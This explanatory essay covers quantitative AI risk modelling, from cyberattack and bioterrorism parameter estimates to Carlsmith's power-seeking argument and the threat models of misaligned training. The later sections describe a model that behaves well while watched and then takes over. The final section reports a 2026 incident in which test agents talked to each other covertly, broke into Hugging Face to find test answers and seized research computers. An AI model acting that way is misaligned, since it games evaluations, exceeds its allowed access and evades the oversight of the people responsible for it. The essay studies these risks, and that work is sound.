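In principle, the team can update the estimates by entering new benchmark scores. This works only until AI systems can do all the benchmark tasks. After that, the model's risk estimate stays the same however much more capable the systems become.

### When one step depends on another

Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers succeed at each of them half the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

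Now suppose that half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the other half are unskilled and succeed with probability 0.1. The average at each step is still 0.5. But the whole attack now succeeds with probability

(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.295

or about 30%, nearly ten times as often. The two cases look identical to anyone who knows only the average for each step.

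Multiplying gives the right answer if each number is the chance of completing a step given success at the earlier ones. An attacker who has completed the first step is probably one of the skilled ones, so the chance of completing the second is 0.82, the chance of completing the third after that is 0.89, and so on. Murray and colleagues do ask their experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. They also fix the attacker's approximate size and budget, which leaves less room for differences in skill than in this example. Experts still need some care to answer correctly, because one who pictures a typical gang at every step will say 0.5 each time.

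Dependence between steps can distort estimates of uplift even more than estimates of risk. Suppose AI raises the unskilled attackers' chance at each step from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves the skilled attackers' chances unchanged. The average per step rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and if you treat the steps as independent, the chance of a successful attack rises more than fivefold, from 3% to 17%. In fact it rises only from 29.5% to 31.1%, because nearly all the unskilled attackers still fail at one of the five steps. Assuming independence would therefore greatly overstate the value of a safeguard that kept this AI system away from them.

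For alternative routes, assuming independence has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If there are three ways in and each works half the time, independence gives an 87.5% chance that at least one works. With the same mix of skilled and unskilled attackers, the chance is about 64%, because the unskilled ones tend to fail at all three. So assuming independence can make an estimate either too high or too low.

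The four factors also depend on one another. If an attack succeeds more often, more gangs will presumably attempt it, but Murray and colleagues don't include this connection. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the work, asked whether attacks would become much more common once they were very profitable, and whether defenders would respond to heavy losses by improving their defences. One of the modellers replied that the models assume all parameters are independent, which limits them. The question of independence also comes up in arguments that estimate the chance of an AI takeover by multiplying the probabilities of their premises.

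### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which an arrow from one event or condition to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the items that point to it. In the five-step example, you would add an item for the attacker's skill with arrows to all five steps, and the probability of completing all five would be 30% instead of 3%. You can also reason backward. If you see an attacker complete the first step, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 50% to 90%, which makes the remaining steps more likely to succeed.

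SaferAI's scenarios are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones in which each step of the attack depends only on the step before it and on a benchmark score. Jackson, Raman and colleagues want to use fuller networks to set risk thresholds, the points at which a risk becomes intolerable. In the company policies they reviewed, most thresholds for cyberattacks describe capabilities. Microsoft's, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low or medium skill, without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. Magic, an AI company, has one of the few thresholds with a number, which includes a tenfold cut in the cost for an expert to find previously unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues would instead break a threat such as phishing into measurable variables, connect them in a network, and update the estimate as evidence arrives.

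A fuller network can include defences as well as attacks, but Jackson and colleagues describe two serious limits in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The first is that the arrows can't form a loop, although real causes can. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, heavier losses lead to better defences, and better defences make attacks less profitable. Analysts can represent this by giving each month its own copy of every item, but then they have to estimate many more probabilities. The second limit is that the probability tables grow very quickly. An item with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which no expert could estimate with any confidence.

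A fuller network therefore may not give better answers. If the extra connections are guesses, adding them may replace one known error, the assumption of independence, with many unknown ones. A reasonable compromise is to add only the few shared causes that are likely to matter most, such as the attacker's skill or the AI system's general ability.

### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, the way flood modellers check their predictions against flood records, because the catastrophes haven't happened and the model is meant to help prevent them. Even for ordinary cybercrime, victims conceal attacks and published loss figures differ widely. As criminals come to use AI for everything, there will also be fewer attacks without AI to use as a baseline.

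*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* came out of a workshop with 22 experts, who discussed some partial checks. Analysts can vary an input and see whether the conclusion changes, which shows how much that input matters but not whether the model is right. They can also test a single step by giving an AI system to some novices but not others, then comparing the results with experts' estimates. This seems the most promising check because it could prove an estimate wrong, but nobody can run such a trial on a state's espionage unit. Simulated experts need testing too. Their estimates tend to be coherent, but it isn't known whether they are accurate, and using an AI model to estimate how dangerous AI models are is somewhat circular.

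The case against using such numbers in policy is that they look like measurements but are mostly opinions. An official who reads that a new AI system adds $72 million a year to expected damage may not realise that the inputs came from nine people, or from one AI model playing five people, or that a different group might have said $7 million. Some workshop participants said that when the data are poor, a more elaborate model can give a false sense of accuracy while its results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can support.

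SaferAI replies that published numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree. When two people say that AI "significantly" helps ransomware gangs, one may mean a 20% increase and the other a tenfold increase. Writing down their estimates may show that they agree about the chance of success and differ only on how many new gangs will appear, which someone can then study. Numerical predictions are also easier to test than a word like "significantly", which fits almost any outcome. If a model implies ten times the damage and recorded losses stay flat for years, something in the model is probably wrong.

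This is a good reason to make and publish estimates, but not to put the totals into a law. SaferAI's own advice about its exact figures suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A company that releases an AI system has judged the risk acceptable, with or without numbers, and if it hasn't estimated any of the steps, outsiders have less to criticise.

How accurate a number has to be depends on the decision. A regulator setting a limit on total risk needs to know that the true figure isn't higher than the estimate. Nine scenarios can't show this because they leave out most kinds of attack. Choosing between safeguards is less demanding, because two models can differ widely on annual damage and still rank the same safeguard first, though their agreement means less if both rely on the same benchmarks and experts. If the safeguards cost the same and work equally well, the hospital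 in the example only needs to know whether criminals get in more often with bought passwords or with phishing, so its probabilities for the three routes don't have to be accurate.

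## How much could AI assistance raise the risk of a biological attack, and which safeguards lower it?

There is some record of how often ransomware gangs attack and how often they succeed. There is much less evidence on whether AI makes an epidemic caused by terrorists more likely, because no terrorist has ever caused one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites a review that counted nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. The report tries to turn the results of biological tests on AI systems into an annual probability and a death toll, and it includes enough of the working for readers to see which assumptions matter.

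### From test results to expected deaths

Righetti's pathway begins with a "lone wolf", one person or a very small group who makes a known virus and releases it to start an epidemic. He leaves out states and better-funded groups, partly because they can plausibly do this already, so AI would give them less uplift. The model multiplies six parameters:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

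- A is the number of people who could afford the equipment.
- L is the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory if nobody interfered.
- O is the share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions, where they have to obtain materials and avoid detection.
- R is the share of these capable people who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which here means at least 10,000 deaths.
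- D is the number of deaths if it does.

The first four depend on training, so Righetti estimates them for three groups. An arrow marks a value that changes when AI helps.

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science, technology, engineering and maths graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
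| Would also succeed outside it (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

E is 20% and D is 2.5 million, with or without AI. (Righetti's tables label the O row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his text and his arithmetic treat it as a success rate.)

For the AI-assisted case, he imagines two trials with worrying results. In one, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus in the laboratory by ten percentage points. In the other, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. He assumes nobody has added new safeguards in response. He leaves O unchanged because he expects AI's help with planning to roughly offset the lower ability of the extra people who get that far.

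He then ran 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations of the model. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges.

| | Baseline | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15%–13%) |
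| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers' annual chance | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |
| Reviewers' expected deaths | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have no PhD in biology and Righetti thinks they are much less likely to attempt an attack. In the baseline, people with PhDs in biology are about an eighth of the capable people but account for about 70% of the expected attacks. With AI, more than 60% of the expected attacks come from science graduates.

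Much of the increase comes from an assumption that laboratory experiments can't test. Righetti doubles R for everyone without a PhD, reasoning that more people will try if they know AI makes success more likely. Without that doubling, the AI-assisted risk would be about 40% lower.

The two ranges overlap a good deal, and the top of the baseline range is higher than the central AI-assisted estimate. But most of the uncertainty is common to both estimates, so the overlap doesn't mean AI might make no difference. If would-be attackers are ten times as common as Righetti thinks, both figures are ten times too low and the ratio between them stays the same. The sevenfold increase is therefore probably more reliable than either percentage.

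The reviewers' estimates are lower than Righetti's but similar. The similarity is less reassuring because they had read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own numbers. Some reviewers gave ranges for the same parameter that didn't overlap. Outsiders also can't check E properly, since Righetti relied heavily on private conversations with experts and published few details because they could be sensitive.

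In a third scenario, AI also helps identify a more dangerous virus. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000, mainly because D is four times as large.

### Why the table doesn't multiply out

Multiplying the entries for each group and adding the results gives an annual risk of 0.17% in the baseline and 1.4% with AI, with 4,300 and 34,000 expected deaths respectively. Righetti reports risks of 0.15% and 1.0%, with 2,000 and 14,000 expected deaths. The differences in expected deaths are too large to come from rounding.

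His results are medians, the middle values of the simulated results, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. For example, if two independent quantities are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9, each has a median of 2, and the product of the medians is 4. But the nine equally likely pairs have products of 1, 2, 2, 4, 9, 9, 18, 18 and 81, so the median product is 9. For independent quantities, the average of the product does equal the product of the averages. Here each quantity has an average of 4, and the nine products have an average of 16.

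For some distributions, including the lognormal, the product of the medians is exactly the median of the product. Righetti uses the lognormal, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values, for several parameters. But he uses a different curve for percentages. He also adds up three groups, and the median of a sum isn't generally the sum of the medians.

The table also mixes medians with averages. The 2.5 million deaths are an average, raised by a small chance of an enormous epidemic. A lognormal distribution with Righetti's range of 100,000 to 10 million has a median of about 1 million. He also gives O for people without a PhD as 33% in one table and 26% in another, which look like the average and the median of the same distribution.

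"Expected deaths" normally means an average, but the figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of the simulated totals. If those totals are roughly lognormal, their averages are about four times as high. An official comparing this risk with the average annual toll of natural pandemics should use the averages.

### What other forecasters expected

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Several other AI capabilities raised the estimate by similar amounts.

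Most participants thought AI wouldn't pass this test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already around 1.5%.

Later in 2025, the institute put a similar question to 77 forecasters, and their median was again 0.3%, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two groups differed and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But the wider definition should have raised the estimate. Perhaps the first group took a high test score to mean that AI would give practical help in a laboratory, and the score looked less alarming once AI had achieved it and nothing obvious had changed.

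### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on practical help comes from a trial run by the non-profit Active Site and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks, including three core tasks that stood in for the work of reconstructing a virus. The team registered its plan before the trial began.

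Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026).

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Based on the published counts, the 95% interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of about ten percentage points to an increase of about seven. So mid-2025 models seem to have provided less than the ten-point uplift in Righetti's AI-assisted case, at least for novices working under these conditions.

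A smaller uplift could still matter a great deal. Suppose 5% of science graduates could make a virus with AI's help, compared with 1% without it. This trial would probably have missed an increase of that size. In Righetti's model, the same increase would add about 260,000 capable people and nearly double the expected number of attacks, even if nobody became more willing to try.

The result surprised most of the forecasters in the second survey. Their median prediction had been 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while the virologists predicted 30% and 40%. When 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

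That is a modest change for people whose predictions had been so inaccurate, but it seems reasonable because the survey counted accidental releases as well as attacks, and the trial gives little evidence about how often professional laboratories have accidents. The trial also didn't examine attack planning, how many people want to commit an attack, or how much AI helps people who already have laboratory experience.

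For the same reasons, a large uplift in the trial wouldn't have confirmed the risk. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose to 0.7%, or to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The forecasters thought a tenfold increase in laboratory success would raise the risk about fourfold.

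AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025, but nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. After seeing the first trial's result, the forecasters' median prediction was that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They had overestimated AI's help in the first trial, so they may have overcorrected.

A newer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave novices tasks on a computer instead and found that AI helped them substantially. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28%, while experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, according to the Hindustan Times. AI models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices therefore failed to draw on much of the models' ability, even when they only had to answer questions.

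### Is practical skill the real barrier?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words, such as the touch needed to keep cells alive in a dish. If making a virus depends on it, even a model trained on every textbook may not be able to teach the process well.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argued that much of the alarm about AI rested on a single early step, access to information. An attacker also needs specialist training, materials and a laboratory, and no study had connected better information with success at these later steps. The evidence was weak even for the early step. In two experiments, with 45 and 100 participants, people with AI and the internet didn't produce significantly better plans than people with the internet alone. The paper concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and asked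 researchers to study the whole chain of steps.

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker who gets AI help with a few steps is still very unlikely to succeed. If an attack needs seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole attack has less than a 1% chance. This is true for any one attacker, but if AI raised three of the seven steps to 90%, the chance of success would go from 0.8% to 4.6%, nearly six times as high. Whether that matters depends on how many people try, which is why Righetti's model includes A and R as well as L. These figures assume the steps are independent, which they probably aren't.

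In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) take nearly the opposite view, arguing that words can convey much more of the necessary skill than the sceptics suppose. They think safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemistry for a bomb, and to past efforts to write down the steps of difficult virological work. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged that these gave accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory task.

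The trial seems to count against this, since participants who had newer models did no better than those without. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND read the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. Two experts who know which questions to ask and can recognise a bad answer may get much better guidance than a novice.

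The trial doesn't prove either side right. The novices may have failed because written advice can't teach laboratory skill, or because the advice was wrong. The difference matters for forecasts because developers are likely to fix wrong answers before they can give novices manual skill. The next trial could test the two explanations by adding a third group that exchanges written messages with a human expert. If that group also failed, tacit knowledge would look like the main barrier, but if it did well, better models would probably help novices too.

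### Screening DNA orders and restricting AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its experts how safeguards would change the risk if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, an extreme case in which the median risk was 1.25% a year. They considered two measures. First, developers would keep the most capable AI models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and would protect them against "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Second, major economies would legally require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median risk fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline.

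Safeguards on models make it harder to get AI's help with laboratory work or planning, so in Righetti's terms they keep L, and to some extent O, from rising. Screening acts on O, when an attacker has to obtain material.

The 0.4% is the risk with both measures in place, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Together they remove about nine tenths of the increase from AI. If they were equally effective and worked independently, each alone would remove about two thirds of the increase and leave the risk at about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, and there is no particular reason to think the two are equally effective.

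Safeguards on AI models and screening also differ in how far they could reduce the risk. Perfect model safeguards could at best lower Righetti's 1.0% to the baseline of 0.15%, because some people could carry out an attack without AI. If screening stopped half of the attackers who would otherwise succeed, it would halve both figures. It also works when the attacker has used a model with no safeguards. But a model developer can restrict access for everyone who uses its service, while screening depends on every supplier taking part.

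Until recently, suppliers of synthetic DNA in the United States screened orders voluntarily. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the process from inside the industry. A company compares each order with sequences associated with pathogens and toxins. If something looks worrying, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Screening costs money, delays some orders and loses others, so a company that skips it can win business from one that doesn't. Gammack wants the government to make screening compulsory.

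In November 2026, the US government adopted a partial measure that will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report (王, 2026). The requirement takes effect in stages over 340 days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must implement it, has received no matching increase in funding.

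The policy is considerably weaker than the law the forecasters imagined. It covers scientists with federal grants, while Righetti's model is about private individuals spending their own money. It could still affect those individuals if suppliers decide that screening everyone is simpler than running two systems, as the biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes they will. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market could spread screening abroad in a similar way, alongside separate efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. But the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% can't be attributed to the new policy, because that forecast assumed a legal duty in all major economies as well as safeguards on the AI models.

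Vaccines and prepared hospitals would act later, on E and D. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. In Righetti's model, halving the deaths from an epidemic saves as many expected lives as halving the number of attacks. The same preparations would also help in a natural pandemic, a benefit his model doesn't count.

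The next decision on DNA screening is up to Congress. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the government has designed a workable system for the science it funds, and that only legislation can extend it to everyone else. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, which Gammack supports, would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers.

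## How does the path run when the AI system itself is the source of the harm?

The fraudster, the ransomware gang and the lone attacker with a virus all want to do harm, and AI only helps them. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users didn't intend, adds a path to harm that doesn't require any such person. The system gains power because power helps it achieve its aims, and eventually people can no longer correct or stop it.

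*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks this pathway into six premises and gives each a probability. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI risk research, set 2070 as the deadline because many of his readers could expect to live until then.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, meaning AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand fairly accurately what they could gain from having power over people.

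Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any objective, so an AI system that plans well and understands its situation has a reason to seek them, even if it doesn't hate people or want power for its own sake. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. If people would object to the system's objective, it also has a reason to stop them from interfering.

Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them is legitimate.

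| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
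| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%, and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. He had little confidence in the exact figure. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Raising the probabilities of just two premises, 3 and 5, from 40% to 60% would be enough, giving 11.6%.

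### What evidence would change the numbers?

The evidence for the first premise is AI progress. Carlsmith based his 65% estimate on forecasts he doesn't discuss in the report, and he invited readers to substitute their own. The estimate should rise if AI systems begin to beat leading experts on long, open-ended projects, and fall if progress stalls for years.

His main doubt about the second premise was that businesses might get what they need from collections of specialised systems, none of which plans or understands much about the wider world. What customers pay for is therefore good evidence of how strong the incentive to build APS systems is. It is weaker than he thought if they mostly buy narrow tools, and stronger if they pay for agents that can run a project for days without help.

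The third premise is harder to assess because it compares two difficulties. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, whatever the circumstances. But a developer needs only a system that won't seek power in the circumstances it meets, and the developer can also limit the system's abilities and surroundings. The probability estimate should fall if there is evidence that training against visible misbehaviour also removes it when nobody is watching. It should rise if systems pass safety tests and then behave differently in use, or if developers fix a problem in one model and find a subtler version in the next.

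Some researchers have tried to settle part of this by proving mathematically that agents with a wide variety of goals will tend to seek power. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems and applies them to two prominent examples. If these challenges succeed, we learn more about premise 3 from the behaviour of real systems than from the proofs.

Premise 4 depends on how people respond to smaller failures. The premise involves a trillion dollars of damage. For comparison, Carlsmith notes that Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion and the Chernobyl disaster about $770 billion, in 2021 dollars. He expected a good number of less serious incidents, or warning shots, to come first, so the premise requires that developers and governments did not respond to them adequately. It becomes more likely if companies know their systems misbehave but keep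 deploying them because their competitors do the same.

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be fatal. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he predicts that any warning would be wasted. His example is COVID-19, which cost about $10 trillion, yet he didn't expect it to end risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the much stronger reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were far smaller disasters.

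Soares also thinks there would be few large warnings, because only a narrow range of AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. This is a disagreement about premise 5. Carlsmith thought a system might cause enormous damage and still fail to take over, since it would have to hide from people who were looking for it, and might need money, computing power and human labour that others could deny it. A series of increasingly serious incidents that people managed to contain would support Carlsmith's view, while a jump in ability from one model to the next that left defenders far behind would support Soares's. Carlsmith had some sympathy for Soares's argument and was considering raising his probability for premise 5.

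Premise 6 is partly an ethical question, so no experiment can settle it. Someone who expected the AI systems to create a wonderful future might reject the premise. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI may be right, but he wants people to choose this knowingly rather than have it forced on them by systems they failed to control.

### What goes wrong in training?

Carlsmith doesn't describe how engineers would come to build a misaligned APS system. DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) counts this as a weakness, because the gap makes it hard to derive a research project from his argument. The review compares accounts of misalignment by its technical cause and by how it leads to catastrophe.

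One technical cause is specification gaming, in which the developers reward something other than what they want. For example, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to keep collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race, because the targets earned points. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the rewards are correct but the system learns the wrong goal from them. Suppose trainers reward a customer-service agent only when it solves a complaint, but every complaint in training has a quick solution. The agent may learn to end conversations quickly, and nobody will notice until customers bring it harder problems.

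Several of the accounts in the review combine both causes and end in power-seeking, but they get there in different ways:

- Paul Christiano starts from training as a search through a huge number of possible policies. One that wants influence will score well, because pleasing the people in charge is a good way to gain influence while you have none. Much later, when society depends heavily on AI, one system's failure sets off a cascade of others that people can't reverse.
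- Ajeya Cotra imagines a single model, "Alex", that a company trains on many tasks with human feedback. Alex comes to understand how its evaluators think, and behaves well for as long as they are in control. The company then runs many copies of Alex to automate research, and when human control slips, Alex has reason to take over.
- Richard Ngo looks at which goals training would reinforce in many different settings. These include obedience and honesty, but also sounding persuasive and acquiring resources. He expects obedience and honesty to hold up less well as tasks become longer and harder for people to supervise.

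Because the accounts differ, a safeguard that works in one may do little in another. A law that kept people in charge of weapons might stop Christiano's cascade (the reviewers ask why governments wouldn't pass one), but it wouldn't make Alex honest. More careful human feedback would reduce specification gaming, but in Cotra's account it could also teach Alex what the evaluators notice, and the company might take the better behaviour as proof of safety.

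Cotra assumes that companies race ahead, that human feedback is enough to train very powerful systems, and that nobody takes more than basic precautions. The reviewers thought she made a strong case on those assumptions, which they considered pessimistic but not implausible. When discussing Christiano's account in 2022, they also noted that there was little evidence of AI systems developing a tendency to seek power.

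### Does multiplying the premises make the risk look too small?

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and concluded that he had very little chance, but Trump won. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, used this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes the three mistakes Yudkowsky had in mind.

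The first mistake is to forget that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely, as with the skilled and unskilled attackers. Even someone who remembers this may not adjust enough, because it is hard to change your mind about Trump after victories you are only imagining. The second is to overlook other ways of reaching the same result. The third is to avoid assigning probabilities near 0% or 100%, so that a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

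Soares thinks Carlsmith's report has this problem. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability of about 50%, and multiplying these gives 1 in 2ⁿ for *n* premises, whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three premises and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

Soares also objects to how the argument treats survival. In Carlsmith's version, humanity is safe if any one of the six premises is false, which makes safety look easy. But you could instead list what humanity needs to survive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take it seriously. Soares's illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without meeting all three conditions, since even a mediocre group of researchers might solve an easy problem.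 The reply is fair, but Soares makes the same objection to Carlsmith's list, that the outcome doesn't require every item on it.

Carlsmith defends splitting the estimate into steps because some claims do need many things to be true. The chance that lightning will hit you while a shark is eating you, just after you have won the lottery, is tiny, and describing it as a single event is no reason to raise your estimate. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe in one go still relies on assumptions about timing, technical difficulty and human responses, but hides them. A bias in one method also doesn't prove that another is better.

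Kaufman adds that businesses routinely estimate what share of potential customers will complete each step towards a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure. He gives no data for this. A business can also correct its estimates by watching thousands of customers, which nobody can do with AI takeovers. He also admits that he once made a version of the third mistake. His first estimate of whether freezing his body could one day let him live again included so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

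Several sets of estimates now exist for Carlsmith's premises. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reports the median answers, as of May 2023, of superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment.

| | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
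| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |
| Estimate with less splitting | 5% (three premises) | 1% (overall) | 77% (three premises) |

Splitting does seem to lower the result for Soares and the superforecasters. It made almost no difference for Carlsmith, but he had deliberately made his two versions consistent. The superforecasters' overall figure is five times the product of their answers, as the critics would predict, but this gap may have nothing to do with psychology. The answers are medians, and as with the bioterrorism estimates, the product of medians can differ a good deal from the median of the products.

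This bias can't explain most of the disagreement, whatever its size. Soares's product is more than 13 times Carlsmith's, while his own two estimates differ by only eight percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith comes from premise 3 (how hard alignment is) and premise 5 (whether large-scale damage would turn into a takeover).

The superforecasters' answers are a good argument for splitting the estimate into premises, because you couldn't tell from the totals what would change their minds. Their overall estimate was a fifth of Carlsmith's, but they thought the first three premises were twice as likely to be true together as he did (42% against 21%). They were much more optimistic about what would happen next, and their product for the last three premises is about one fiftieth of his. To change their minds, you would have to show that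 people can't contain misaligned systems. Further evidence that such systems are coming would hardly matter.

The critics are right that the product isn't the total risk. Carlsmith himself calls it a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. The critics are also right that a common cause, such as a very rapid increase in AI abilities, could make the later premises almost certain once the earlier ones had come true. It makes sense to estimate the total risk and the individual premises separately, and then to explain any large difference between the total and the product. The premises may leave out a route to catastrophe, or the estimate of the total may depend on an assumption that looks weak once written down.

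### What happened in 2026?

The best-documented case so far is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents communicated with one another without permission, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and 19 July, they also gained control of a group of research computers inside OpenAI.

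People had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity later that month. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the activity was. Their repairs happened to cut off the agents' communication, but the agents had restored it by 8 July. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity, and staff investigated, began stopping the tests, and later quarantined the main model involved. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

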